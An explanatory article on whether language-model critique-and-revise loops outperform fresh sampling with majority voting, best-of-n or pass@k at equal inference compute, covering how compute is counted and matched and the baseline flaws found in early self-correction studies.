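# Do critique and revision beat fresh attempts at equal inference compute?

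## What is a critique-and-revise loop, and why compare it with fresh attempts?

A critique-and-revise loop is a way to get a better answer from a language model without retraining it. The model answers a question, a critic (usually the same model under a new prompt) critiques the answer, and the model rewrites the answer using the critique. The cycle can run once or many times. In their critical survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues call the three stages initial response generation, feedback and refinement. Researchers have tried the procedure, mostly calling it self-correction, on arithmetic, program code, question answering, dialogue and the removal of toxic language from text.

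Each stage of the loop is a separate call to the model, and each call uses inference compute, the computation that goes into running a trained model. Extra calls can raise accuracy even without critique. A model that answers a question several times and returns its most frequent answer, a method called voting, often does better than the same model answering once. A loop's gain over a single answer may therefore come from the critique, the extra calls, or both. To separate the two, researchers compare the loop with a procedure that uses the same compute but no critique. They have not yet settled which does better. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) reports that, at equal compute, its new revision method matches voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and trails it by up to 7.3 points on the others.

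### One word problem, seven calls

The standard example of such a loop is Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023). A single model, with no extra training, writes the answer, the critique and the rewrite, using a different prompt for each.

A word problem shows the steps. It follows one that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) use in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. How much does she earn a day? (Nine eggs are left, so 18 dollars.) An imagined run of Self-Refine might go like this:

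1. The model reads the question and writes out a solution. It takes away the three breakfast eggs, forgets the baking, and arrives at 26 dollars.
2. The model receives the question together with its own solution and a request for feedback. It writes that the solution leaves out the four eggs that go into baking.
3. The model receives the question, the solution and the feedback, and writes a new solution: 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, and 9 × 2 = 18 dollars.

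Steps 2 and 3 repeat until some stopping condition holds, such as a fixed number of rounds or a critique that lists no errors. This run went well, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that. The model might have approved the 26 dollars in its first critique. In the second, it might object to the 18 because it can't look up the right answer, and the next rewrite could then spoil a correct solution.

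One answer plus $R$ rounds of critique and rewriting takes $1 + 2R$ calls, so three rounds take seven. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, also count seven calls for Self-Refine, compared with one for a single answer, on a task of writing text that includes given words.

Three full rounds take seven calls, but a loop with a stopping rule can use far fewer, so measuring its compute requires counting the calls it actually made. In the experiments of *ATLAS* (2026), the feedback call accepted the first draft on most questions, and Self-Refine stopped after two calls. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) found an extreme case with Reflexion, a related loop in which the model retries only if it judges its own answer wrong. A model with 1.5 billion parameters judged its answer right on every question, so it never retried, and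 the method amounted to a single solution plus a self-check.

The seven calls can instead be used for fresh attempts, where the model gets the egg problem seven times without seeing its earlier work. The attempts differ because the model samples each word at random from a range of likely continuations. If the seven final answers are 18, 26, 18, 14, 18, 18 and 26 dollars, the procedure returns the most frequent one, 18, which has four votes.

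Both procedures made seven calls to the same model. They differ in what the model reads before it writes, and also in how many solutions they produce. The seven fresh attempts yield seven solutions. The loop yields four, because three of its calls went into critiques. For the loop to come out ahead, the critiques have to be worth more than the three solutions they displaced. The trade can be much steeper than that: at an equal budget *Adaptive Replay Refinement* collects about six times fewer votes than plain majority voting, because much of its compute goes into revisions. (Calls are only a rough unit of cost, since a critique may be much shorter or longer than a solution.)

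### Why a gain over one answer proves little

Mirzaei uses this count to explain the confound. An improvement from the first answer to the rewritten one is informative, but the loop also used seven times the compute, and more compute helps on its own.

A little arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that each fresh attempt at a question is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A vote over seven attempts is sure to return the right answer whenever at least four of them are right, which happens with probability

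$$\sum_{j=4}^{7}\binom{7}{j}\,0.6^{j}\,0.4^{7-j}\approx 0.71.$$

The true figure is somewhat higher if the wrong attempts scatter over different answers, because three correct votes can then be enough. A critique-and-revise loop that raised accuracy from 60% to 68% on questions like this one would seem to gain eight points from self-criticism when compared with the single answer. But it would score at least three points lower than the vote, which uses the same number of calls.

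Voting isn't guaranteed to help either, because it picks the model's most common answer even when that answer is wrong. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right and all the wrong attempts agree, the same calculation shows that the vote is right only 29% of the time, compared with 40% for a single attempt.

Sampling alone has produced large gains on real benchmarks. Wang and colleagues tested PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The model's accuracy was 56.5% with a single solution, built by taking the most probable word at each step, and 74.4% with a vote over 40 sampled solutions, with no critique or further training. Forty attempts is a far bigger budget than seven, and the gain varied considerably with the task and the model. PaLM-540B improved only from 79.0% to 80.7% on a benchmark of commonsense questions,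 and UL2-20B, a much weaker model, improved from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Because no standard correction can be subtracted from a loop's reported gain, the experimenter has to run the resampling baseline on the same model and the same questions.

### Voting, best-of-n and the selector

A resampling method samples several answers, then uses a selector to choose which one to return. The selector can be a vote count, the model itself, a reward model (a separate model that scores answers) or a checker such as a set of software tests.

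In majority voting, which Wang and colleagues named self-consistency, the selector is a count. A program reads the final answer $a_i$ off each of $m$ solutions, ignores the reasoning that led to it, and returns

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

the answer with the most votes, as in the 18 dollars above. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the solution, adjusted for length. On GSM8K this gave 74.1%, no better than the plain count, because the model rated its right and wrong solutions as about equally likely. Voting needs answers that a program can match with one another. Seven numbers are easy to count, whereas seven essays will almost never coincide, and Wang and colleagues restrict the method to problems with a fixed set of possible answers unless somebody supplies a good measure of agreement between texts.

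Best-of-n samples $n$ fresh attempts and returns the one that a selector ranks highest. For the egg problem, the model might read its own seven solutions side by side and name the one it finds most convincing. That can be a poor way to choose. Mirzaei drew eight solutions per question and compared the model's pick with the most common answer among the eight. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the most common answer scored 8.0 points higher on one mathematics benchmark and 11.3 points higher on the other. With a model of 7 billion, the differences were 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to tell from zero. Both methods chose from the same solutions, so the selector accounts for the whole difference.

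At the far end stands the perfect checker, a selector that always recognises a correct answer. Its score has a name of its own: pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ fresh attempts is correct. The measure is standard for program code, where an attempt counts as correct if it passes all the tests. The usual estimator goes back to Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. In the form that *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) gives, a researcher samples $n$ programs for a problem, finds that $c$ of them pass, and computes

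$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ programs drawn from the $n$ are all failures. With ten programs of which three pass, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53.

The choice of selector can matter more than anything else in the comparison. In the example with a 0.6 chance per attempt, a vote over seven attempts is right at least 71% of the time. A perfect checker would succeed whenever at least one of the seven is right, which has probability $1 - 0.4^7$, or 99.8%. A loop that is right 90% of the time would therefore beat resampling with a vote but lose to resampling with a perfect checker. A claim that a loop is "better than best-of-seven" is ambiguous unless it names the selector.

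A critique-and-revise loop may also get outside help. Huang and colleagues call it intrinsic self-correction when a model tries to correct its answer using only its own abilities, without external feedback. The egg example is intrinsic. It would not be if the experimenter used an answer key to stop the loop as soon as it reached 18 dollars, because that would protect a right answer from further rewriting. A loop that runs a program against tests and feeds the errors back to the model is not intrinsic either.

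### What the comparison has to do with oversight

Researchers are interested in critique partly because people supervising AI systems have to judge answers they could not easily have produced or checked themselves, such as a summary of a long text they have not read. Critique-and-revise loops rest on a hypothesis that Kamoi and colleagues state as "recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them". If this is true, a model could point out flaws even in answers it could not have got right the first time. Its critiques could then be used both to improve the answer and to help a person check it.

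*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) provides direct evidence that model-written critiques help people evaluate answers. Paid labelers found more flaws with the critiques than without them in every kind of answer tested. They also rated the answers lower and took about the same time. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the number of major and critical ones rose too. The critique model was trained on data from the same pool of labelers, so the experiment does not show that a model can find faults its supervisors would never have thought of.

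Higher accuracy from a critique-and-revise loop is not enough to show that critique improves answers, because the model may only have had more chances to land on the right one. If seven fresh attempts and a vote raise accuracy just as much, the loop's gain is no particular reason to believe that the model found and fixed a real mistake. A supervisor who relied on its critiques would then be trusting text that nobody had shown to contribute anything, so a gain that comes only from extra sampling is weak evidence for the oversight argument.

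The inference is less secure in the other direction. A loop that loses to voting at equal compute may still produce useful critiques, because a vote count doesn't show a supervisor which step of a solution went wrong. The labeler experiment measured the flaws that people found, so it could have had the same result whether or not the model was good at rewriting.

### What the early studies compared

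Early reports mostly compared the loop with the model's own first answer. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that many studies of self-correction lack strong baselines, leaving it unclear whether the loops are better than other uses of the same model calls. One of their examples is RCI, a 2023 method by Kim and colleagues that repeatedly asks a model to criticise and improve its output. On arithmetic, Kim and colleagues compared the corrected answers only with the initial ones, but they included rival methods on MiniWoB++, a set of computer-control tasks. Self-Refine's main results also compare refined output with a single output from the same model, though in a small test people judged it against several samples.

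Comparing a revised answer with the first answer is a fair test of whether revision improved it, but not of whether revision was the best use of the compute. In 2023, Huang and colleagues were already asking for baselines that use equal inference compute. Some studies from that period included such baselines. Kamoi and colleagues list two that used majority voting and two on program code that used pass@k. Equal-compute comparisons have since become more common, but Mirzaei observes that, apart from audits, they appear mostly in papers that propose a new method and use the comparison to show that the method performs better.

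## How is inference compute measured and matched?

A loop and a vote that use the same amount of compute by one measure can use very different amounts by another. In the egg problem, both procedures made seven calls, but a fresh attempt takes only the question as input, while a rewrite also takes the old solution and its critique. To compare the two at equal compute, an experimenter has to choose a unit of compute, count every call in that unit, and then measure the accuracy of voting when it uses as much compute as the loop.

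### Units of cost

Inference compute is easiest to measure in model calls. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) note in *Reasoning in Token Economies* that a researcher can work out the number of calls before running anything. However, counting calls ignores how long each one is.

Tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, do take account of length. Some studies count only the tokens that the model generates, $n_O$, including critiques and self-checks that never reach the user. Others add the input tokens, $n_I$, for a total of $n_I + n_O$. Money is a weighted version of the same total,

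$$\text{price} = \alpha_1 n_I + \alpha_2 n_O,$$

where the company that serves the model sets the two rates. Wang, Jain and colleagues prefer the token total, which they consider a good guide to both price and waiting time. They also point out a discount for resampling: when the model samples several answers to one prompt in parallel, the prompt counts only once towards the price.

FLOPs, or floating-point operations, measure the arithmetic itself. A model with $P$ parameters performs about $2P$ of them for every token it processes, one multiplication and one addition per parameter, whether it reads the token or writes it. The cost of a procedure is then

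$$C \approx \sum_{\text{calls}} 2P\,(T_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}),$$

with $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ the input and output tokens of each call. This is the formula that Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, use. When one model makes all the calls, FLOPs are simply the token total times a constant. They add information when models of different sizes take part. A reward model with 32 billion parameters does about 21 times as much arithmetic per token as the 1.5-billion-parameter model whose solutions it scores, and best-of-n has to pay for that.

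The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* includes it, charging each token

$$2P + 4\,n_{\text{layer}}\,d_{\text{attn}}\,c,$$

where $c$ is the number of earlier tokens, $n_{\text{layer}}$ the number of layers and $d_{\text{attn}}$ the width of the attention computation. For a model with 7.1 billion parameters, 28 layers and a width of 3,584, attention makes up less than 3% of the cost of a prompt and solution that together run to about 1,700 tokens. The share grows with length. By the same formula, attention would cost as much as everything else once a token had about 35,000 others before it, so on very long solutions the simple formula undercharges the calls that reread the most.

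Elapsed time is the least stable unit because it depends on the hardware. Fresh attempts can run side by side, while a rewrite has to wait for its critique. With enough parallel hardware, seven attempts therefore take little longer than one, while a loop of seven calls takes about as long as all seven in a row. On limited hardware, fresh attempts can take longer than revision. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, voting drew its attempts one after another in each processing slot, and the method that mixes revision with sampling needed only 41–61% as many serial steps as voting at equal FLOPs, though at equal latency voting used less than half the FLOPs. A loop can also save time by writing less, because a model can read a whole prompt in one pass but writes its output one token at a time. *CoRefine* (2026) describes a loop that averages 2.7 rounds and uses a small controller network to decide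 when to continue. In one test on AIME24, a set of competition problems, it took 10.4 hours and scored 90.0%, compared with 11.9 hours and 90.6% for a vote over 20 samples.

### What rereading costs

Suppose, hypothetically, a question is 100 tokens long, every solution 300 and every critique 150. The loop's first call reads 100 tokens and writes 300. Each critique reads the question and the latest solution, 400 tokens, and writes 150. Each rewrite reads the question, the solution and the critique, 550 tokens, and writes 300. Including the first call, a loop with three rounds of critique and rewriting reads 2,950 tokens and writes 1,650, while a fresh attempt reads 100 and writes 300.

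| Unit | Loop, three rounds | One fresh attempt | Attempts for the loop's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 1,650 | 300 | 5.5 |
| Model calls | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Money, if an output token costs four times an input token | 9,550 | 1,300 | 7.3 |
| Input plus output tokens | 4,600 | 400 | 11.5 |
| FLOPs, 7 billion parameters | 64.4 trillion | 5.6 trillion | 11.5 |

The critique-and-revision loop has to beat a vote over five or six fresh attempts if only generated tokens are counted, and a vote over eleven or twelve if the tokens it rereads are counted too. If the loop also kept every earlier draft and critique in its prompt, it would read 5,650 tokens, and its total would equal that of about 18 fresh attempts.

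Caching lets a server store its computation for text it has already processed and reuse it when a later prompt begins with the same text. With perfect caching, the loop that keeps its whole history would process each token once, 1,750 in all. A vote would also process the question only once, and the loop would again use as much compute as 5.5 attempts. Counting only generated tokens is therefore about right for a system that reuses everything, while the full total is right for one that reuses nothing. Real systems fall between the two, and a critique prompt that opens with different instructions can't reuse the earlier computation.

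Mirzaei counts generated tokens because they depend least on how a system is set up, and acknowledges that this measure favors the loops most. He could reconstruct the input for best-of-eight, where the model rereads all eight solutions to choose one. Best-of-eight read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for voting. Counting input tokens too widened its deficit in one setting from 7.7 points to 9.1. A loop that loses on generated tokens will usually lose by more on total tokens, but one that wins may not keep its lead, so a paper reporting a win needs to give both counts.

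### Reading the vote's accuracy at the loop's cost

A simple way to equalise budgets is to give every method the same cap. Wang, Jain and colleagues allowed each method at most 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. That meant 20 samples for voting, and ten attempts with nine reflections in between for Reflexion. They plotted accuracy against both calls and tokens, and voting's advantage was larger on the token plots. But methods under the same cap may stop after different numbers of tokens, so a loop that uses 2,600 tokens may have no voting result at 2,600 to compare it with.

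Mirzaei instead measures what each method spent and finds the accuracy of voting at that cost. The procedure goes as follows.

1. Run the loop on every question and add up the tokens of all its calls, critiques and self-checks included. The average per question is the loop's cost, $c$.
2. Have the same model make $K$ fresh attempts at each of the same questions, and record the final answer and length of each. Mirzaei used $K = 16$.
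3. Pick a smaller number $N$. Draw $N$ of the $K$ attempts at random without replacement, take the vote, record whether it is right, and add up the $N$ lengths. Repeat this many times (Mirzaei made 200 draws) and average over draws and questions. The result is one point, with cost $C_N$ and accuracy $A_N$.
4. Do the same for other values of $N$, here 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16. Together the points trace the cost–accuracy curve of voting.
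5. Find the two neighbouring points, $N$ and $M$, whose costs lie on either side of $c$, and read off the accuracy on the straight line between them:

$$A(c) = A_N + \frac{c - C_N}{C_M - C_N}\,(A_M - A_N).$$

6. Subtract $A(c)$ from the loop's accuracy.

Steps 3 to 6 need no further model calls. Drawing $N$ attempts from a pool of $K$ independent ones gives the same distribution of results as making $N$ new attempts, so one pool is enough for the whole curve. The curve is less reliable at its far end than in the middle, because a pool of 16 contains only one set of 16. When Mirzaei repeated the draws with a different random seed, the differences between each method and the baseline changed by at most 0.36 points.

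In a hypothetical example, voting scores 71% at 2,000 tokens per question and 73% at 3,000, while a critique-and-revision loop scores 70% using 2,600 tokens. Linear interpolation gives voting an estimated score of 71 + 0.6 × 2 = 72.2% at 2,600 tokens, so the loop is 2.2 points worse at equal compute. If a single attempt scores 66%, a paper that compared the loop only with a single attempt could still report a four-point improvement.

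A real procedure can reach the interpolated score, even though a vote needs a whole number of attempts. Sending a random 60% of the questions to the larger vote and the rest to the smaller one uses an average of 2,600 tokens per question and gives an expected accuracy of 72.2%. Mirzaei points out that a straight line slightly understates voting's accuracy wherever the curve is flattening out, which favours the loop.

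At low compute, the baseline is understated for a different reason. A vote over two attempts is on average no more accurate than one attempt, because if the two disagree there is no majority. The measured curve is therefore flat between one attempt and two, and a loop that uses about twice the compute of a single answer is compared with a weak baseline. If a vote over three attempts is more accurate than one attempt, randomly using a single attempt on some questions and a three-attempt vote on the rest would give a stronger baseline with the same average compute as the loop.

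Matching average compute also lets a loop with a stopping rule use more compute on some questions than on others, while voting makes the same number of attempts at each. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* instead sets a fixed FLOP budget per question and counts prompts, discarded drafts and calls cut short by the budget toward each method's total. An attempt of the maximum permitted length by its 7-billion-parameter model takes about 25 TFLOPs (trillion FLOPs), so a budget of 800 TFLOPs guarantees 32 attempts. Typical solutions were much shorter, taking about 8 TFLOPs each on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and voting collected about 97 attempts. Setting the number of attempts by maximum length would have given voting about a third of the attempts the budget allowed.

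### Equal samples, unequal compute

*Refining Over Resampling*, which came out in August 2026, holds something else equal. Bilal and colleagues sample eight solutions to each problem and put each one through four rounds of revision. In every round the model continues or rewrites the solution, critiques the result, and then corrects it in the light of the critique. A vote over the eight final solutions gives the answer. The main baseline is a vote over eight unrevised solutions, so both methods vote over eight. But the baseline makes 8 calls, and the loop makes

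$$8 + 8 \times 4 \times 3 = 104.$$

The gap in FLOPs can be even wider than the gap in calls. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, revision used an average of 728 TFLOPs more than the plain vote and 748 more than a single greedy solution (one that takes the most probable token at each step). If a greedy solution uses about as much compute as a sampled one, the plain vote used roughly 22 TFLOPs and revision about 750, which is 34 times as much and enough for more than 270 fresh attempts. The same arithmetic gives a ratio of only about six for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although the number of calls is identical, so the number of calls can be a poor proxy for compute.

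The reported gain from revision is very large for the small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. On MATH500, it scored 26.2% with a greedy solution, 29.4% with a vote over eight samples, 29.6% when a reward model chose among the eight, and 58.0% with revision. The other three models gained 2.6 to 6.6 points over their own eight-sample votes on the same benchmark.

The critiques account for only 2.4 of the 28.6 points the loop gained over voting, or 12 questions out of 500. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critique stage, so that the correcting call saw only the solution, Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6%. Even the 2.4-point difference was not measured at equal compute, because the loop makes 104 calls with critiques and 72 without them. Bilal and colleagues take the ablation as a sign that critique does more than enlarge the token budget. To support that, they would need to give the version without critiques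 the 32 missing calls, as extra rounds or samples, and see whether the 2.4 points remained.

They say openly that their main comparison fixes the number of samples and not the total FLOPs. They do report a compute-normalised gain, the extra accuracy divided by the extra compute:

$$\eta = \frac{10^3\,(a_{\text{loop}} - a_{\text{base}})}{C_{\text{loop}} - C_{\text{base}}},$$

with accuracy $a$ in percentage points and compute $C$ in TFLOPs, both averaged over five benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-1.5B against the eight-sample vote it comes to 17.1 points per 1,000 TFLOPs. As they acknowledge, this is no substitute for scaling the vote up to the same compute. A positive $\eta$ means only that the loop scored higher and cost more. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, $\eta$ against the vote is 2.1, while the step from one greedy answer to eight votes earned about 5.8 points per 1,000 TFLOPs on the same figures. Neither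 number says how much accuracy voting would have gained from the next 2,600 TFLOPs, and only a longer cost–accuracy curve could supply that.

Revision took the larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to 81.6% on MATH500. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, a later study with the same lead author, plain voting with that model scored 83.2% on a budget of 200 TFLOPs per question, less than a tenth of what the revision loop used on average across its benchmarks. The two studies used different prompts and different methods of extracting answers, so the comparison is uncontrolled, but it makes it unlikely that the loop would have beaten voting with equal compute. The later study did not test Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model with the large gain.

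### Where the 26.2% may come from

The starting score of 26.2% looks low, which would leave more room for improvement. Mirzaei ran Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, on 150 of the MATH500 problems. It scored 47.3% with a greedy solution and 58.0% with the most common answer among eight samples. Eight plain attempts on this subset therefore reached the same score that Bilal and colleagues report after 104 calls.

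The two studies may have used different variants of the small model. Bilal and colleagues include "Instruct" in the name of their 7-billion-parameter model but not in the small one's, which suggests that the small one was the base model, trained only to continue text. Published scores for the base model are much closer to their score. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives it 35.0% on MATH, the larger set that MATH500 is drawn from, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) measured 29.6% on MATH500 with greedy decoding.

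A base model's score depends heavily on the prompt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the template around a question determines whether a base model answers it or merely continues the text, and that Qwen2.5 base models improve by about 60% without a template. A model that can do the mathematics may therefore get a low greedy score because it doesn't end with an answer in the expected form.

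Unparsed answers may also have played a part. Bilal and colleagues allow for empty answers in their definitions but do not report how many outputs lacked a readable answer. Their program for comparing answers also does fairly little to reconcile different notations. It removes spaces, one pair of outer braces and trailing zeros, and ignores capitalization. By that description, it would mark a correct fraction wrong if the fraction were typed with a different formatting command from the one in the answer key.

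Revision can fix formatting faults without improving the mathematics, since each rewrite is another chance to present the answer properly. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* found this in two settings with Gemma 4, a Google model. Only 37–41% of first samples ended with an answer in the required box, compared with 98–100% after revision, and the revision method beat voting by 7.0 to 14.5 points.

The small gain from voting limits this explanation somewhat. If attempts lost their answers at random, a vote that skipped the blanks would have recovered many of them, but voting over eight attempts added only 3.2 points to the greedy score. Formatting could explain most of the jump only if the same questions failed repeatedly or the blanks counted as votes. The base model is the more likely reason for the low starting score. How much of the rise to 58.0% came from better-presented answers is unknown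 without a count of readable answers before and after revision.

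## What else must be equal besides compute?

A critique-and-revise loop can use as many tokens as a vote and still have an unfair advantage, for example if a program uses the answer key to determine when the loop stops. Huang and colleagues (2023, published at ICLR 2024) traced several well-known early gains from self-correction to such advantages. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now old, but experiments on any model can have the same faults.

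### Stopping with the answer key

Two early loops, RCI and Reflexion, used correct answers during the run. Huang and colleagues first repeated this set-up. The model answered, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for at most two rounds, and the loop stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key. They then removed the key, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. They tested on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (five options per question) and HotpotQA (questions that require several facts).

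| Model and benchmark | First answer | Up to two rounds, stopped by the key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

As in the egg example, the answer key prevents right answers from being rewritten, so accuracy cannot fall. Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K questions, and when it changed an answer, it made right answers wrong more often than it corrected wrong ones.

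The drop from 75.9% to 74.7% is small. When Huang and colleagues ran an earlier version of GPT-3.5 nine times on the same benchmark, single-answer accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.91 points. The drop is therefore only weak evidence that revision did harm, though the result is good evidence that it did not help. The GPT-4 figures come from only 200 questions per benchmark, and 100 for HotpotQA, but the drop on CommonSenseQA is far too large to be noise. Huang and colleagues attribute it to wrong options that look relevant to the question, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards another option. They also tried three feedback prompts, including one that allowed for the answer being correct, on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and no combination of prompt and model beat the first answer.

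The first version of the paper shows that self-correction needs little skill to raise accuracy when the answer key determines when to stop. Suppose a model answers a CommonSenseQA question once and, if it is wrong, a program guesses at random among the four remaining options until a guess matches the key. Two guesses fix half of the wrong answers on average, so GPT-3.5's accuracy becomes 75.8 + 24.2/2 = 87.9%, compared with 89.7% for self-correction. For GPT-4, two guesses give 91.0% and self-correction gives 85.5%. With four guesses, either model reaches 100%.

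A loop that stops at the first right answer succeeds if any of its answers is right, which is how pass@k counts success. Its fair opponent is therefore a series of fresh attempts that stops by the same key. Two rounds make five calls in all, so the opponent may make up to five attempts, and its score is pass@5. (Allowing only three attempts, because the loop writes three answers, would make the critiques free.)

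Huang and colleagues did not report pass@k on GSM8K, but another of their experiments gives a lower bound. A vote can be right only if at least one attempt is right, so pass@k is never lower than the accuracy of a vote over the same k attempts. With the earlier GPT-3.5 version, voting scored 82.5% over three attempts and 85.3% over six, without using the answer key. The revision loop that used the key scored about the same, at 84.3%, though this is a rough comparison because the model versions and prompts differ. Fresh attempts with the key would have scored at least as high as the vote.

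The value of k matters because pass@k keeps growing with k, so a critique-and-revision loop that beats pass@3 may still lose to pass@10. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) fits curves to pass@k, which it calls coverage, and finds that models from the same family need roughly the same multiple of samples to get from one level of coverage to another.

An answer key can legitimately be used for diagnosis. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) have a model write its reasoning one step at a time, find the first wrong step and resume from just before it. The key lets them test how well the model locates an error separately from whether it notices one. With the key, the method gained 20–40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. When the model had to check its own answers, with a single check per round and no further safeguard, it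 made 10.9% of its correct first answers wrong and fixed 6.2% of its wrong ones. The experiment with the key can fairly compare two ways of locating errors, since both have the key, but showing that resuming from a located error is better than starting afresh would take a pass@k baseline with the same compute. Samanta and colleagues leave open whether such methods correct errors or succeed through structured resampling.

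### A fuller first prompt

Huang and colleagues counted seven calls for Self-Refine on CommonGen-Hard, a task where the model has to write a coherent text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The score is the share of those concepts that appear in the text. Self-Refine's first prompt did not make clear that the model had to use every concept, but in the feedback step the model had to identify the missing ones. The model therefore had a better description of the task when revising than on its first attempt.

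Self-Refine reported that coverage rose from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues reran its prompts on GPT-3.5, and coverage rose from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then added to the first prompt an instruction to include all the concepts. One call with this prompt scored 81.8%, and revising these better drafts with Self-Refine lowered the score to 75.1%.

Matching compute might not have exposed this fault. Seven fresh attempts with the original prompt would all lack the same instruction, so a critique-and-revision loop might well beat the best of them. The prompt for fresh attempts needs to state every requirement in the critique prompt, including the answer format.

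Kamoi and colleagues found more extreme cases in Self-Refine's published prompts. In the dialogue task, the first prompt described the desired responses as not interesting and not very engaging, and the feedback prompt then had the model score them on interest and engagement. In the task of turning positive reviews into negative ones, the worked examples for the first answer included other conversions, while those for the revision were all positive to negative. Tools and training can also be unequal. The RARR method searches the web when it revises an answer but not when it writes the first one, and another method fine-tunes the correcting model more than the answering model.

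Whether such an inequality matters depends on the claim. Kamoi and colleagues require a test of whether revision improves answers to start from the best first answer the model can give. A test of whether a revision loop beats other methods may start from a poor draft, as long as those methods are strong and use comparable compute. RARR could therefore be compared fairly with a method that searches the web before answering, but its gain over its own draft, written without searching, is little evidence that revision helps.

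These faults were common among the prominent early papers. The survey, which covers work up to May 2024, lists five representative studies that reported success from prompting alone. Two used the answer key, and two gave weak prompts for the first answer. The fifth, Chain-of-Verification, tested questions whose answers are lists, such as politicians born in New York, so the model could check each item separately. Kamoi and colleagues chose these papers as examples, so four out of five is not an error rate for the whole field. They still conclude that no major work had shown, under fair conditions, a model correcting itself on general tasks through its own prompted feedback.

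In their checklist, Kamoi and colleagues also ask sceptics to use strong revision prompts before reporting that revision fails. They note that most studies of intrinsic self-correction, including that of Huang and colleagues, use simple feedback prompts. Huang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection in the first version of their paper. They argued that searching for a feedback prompt that raises a benchmark score brings in outside information, and that the same search could improve the first prompt. This is a good argument against tuning only one side's prompts, but a test could still be fair if both sides' prompts were tuned with equal effort on questions separate from the test questions.

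### The one test at equal cost

Huang and colleagues compared voting only with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and respond. People often cite their paper for the claim that self-correction loses to voting at equal compute, but they did not test this for Self-Refine or for the review-and-answer loop they ran on GSM8K.

Huang and colleagues ran three copies of GPT-3.5 for two rounds of debate on the whole GSM8K test set. A single answer scored 76.7%. After one round, with six responses in total, debate scored 83.2%, compared with 85.3% for a vote over six responses. After the second round, with nine responses, debate scored 83.0% and voting scored 88.2%. The earlier debate study had compared debate with a vote over only three responses, which scored 82.5% in this test, so debate had looked slightly better. Matching the number of responses still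 favors debate, because each copy uses extra compute to read what the others wrote.

When the paper tests self-correction without the answer key, it compares three or five model calls with one. Self-correction did no better than a single answer on GSM8K, and voting did considerably better, so it is reasonable to infer that voting would have beaten self-correction there at equal compute. But this inference covers only 2023 models on one benchmark, and it cannot replace a curve of accuracy against compute for the specific loop being evaluated.

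### Matching the selector to the loop

The selector for the fresh attempts should have the same information about correctness as the loop.

| How the loop judges its answers | Fair selector for the fresh attempts |
|---|---|
| The model's own judgement, with final answers that a program can match | Majority vote |
| The model's own judgement, with free text | The same model choosing among the attempts |
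| A reward model | The same reward model |
| Software tests | The same tests |
| The answer key | A perfect checker, scored as pass@k |

Both methods should also have the same help in identifying correct answers. Comparing an intrinsic loop with pass@k favours the fresh attempts, because a pass@k score can't be achieved in practice without a way to recognise the right answer. If the loop uses a reward model and the fresh attempts are decided by a plain vote, the loop has the advantage of information from the reward model's training data. A reward model that rates every draft in the loop should also rank the fresh attempts, and its compute should count on both sides.

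When answers are easy to match, letting the model choose among its own fresh attempts is too weak a baseline for an intrinsic loop, because voting over the same samples did better in Mirzaei's experiment. A plain vote is seldom possible on free text, and letting the model choose has the advantage of using the same judgement as the critique. If the same judge also scores the final answers, that adds a further bias. When a loop repairs programs using test results, the baseline can run the same tests on every fresh program and return one that passes.

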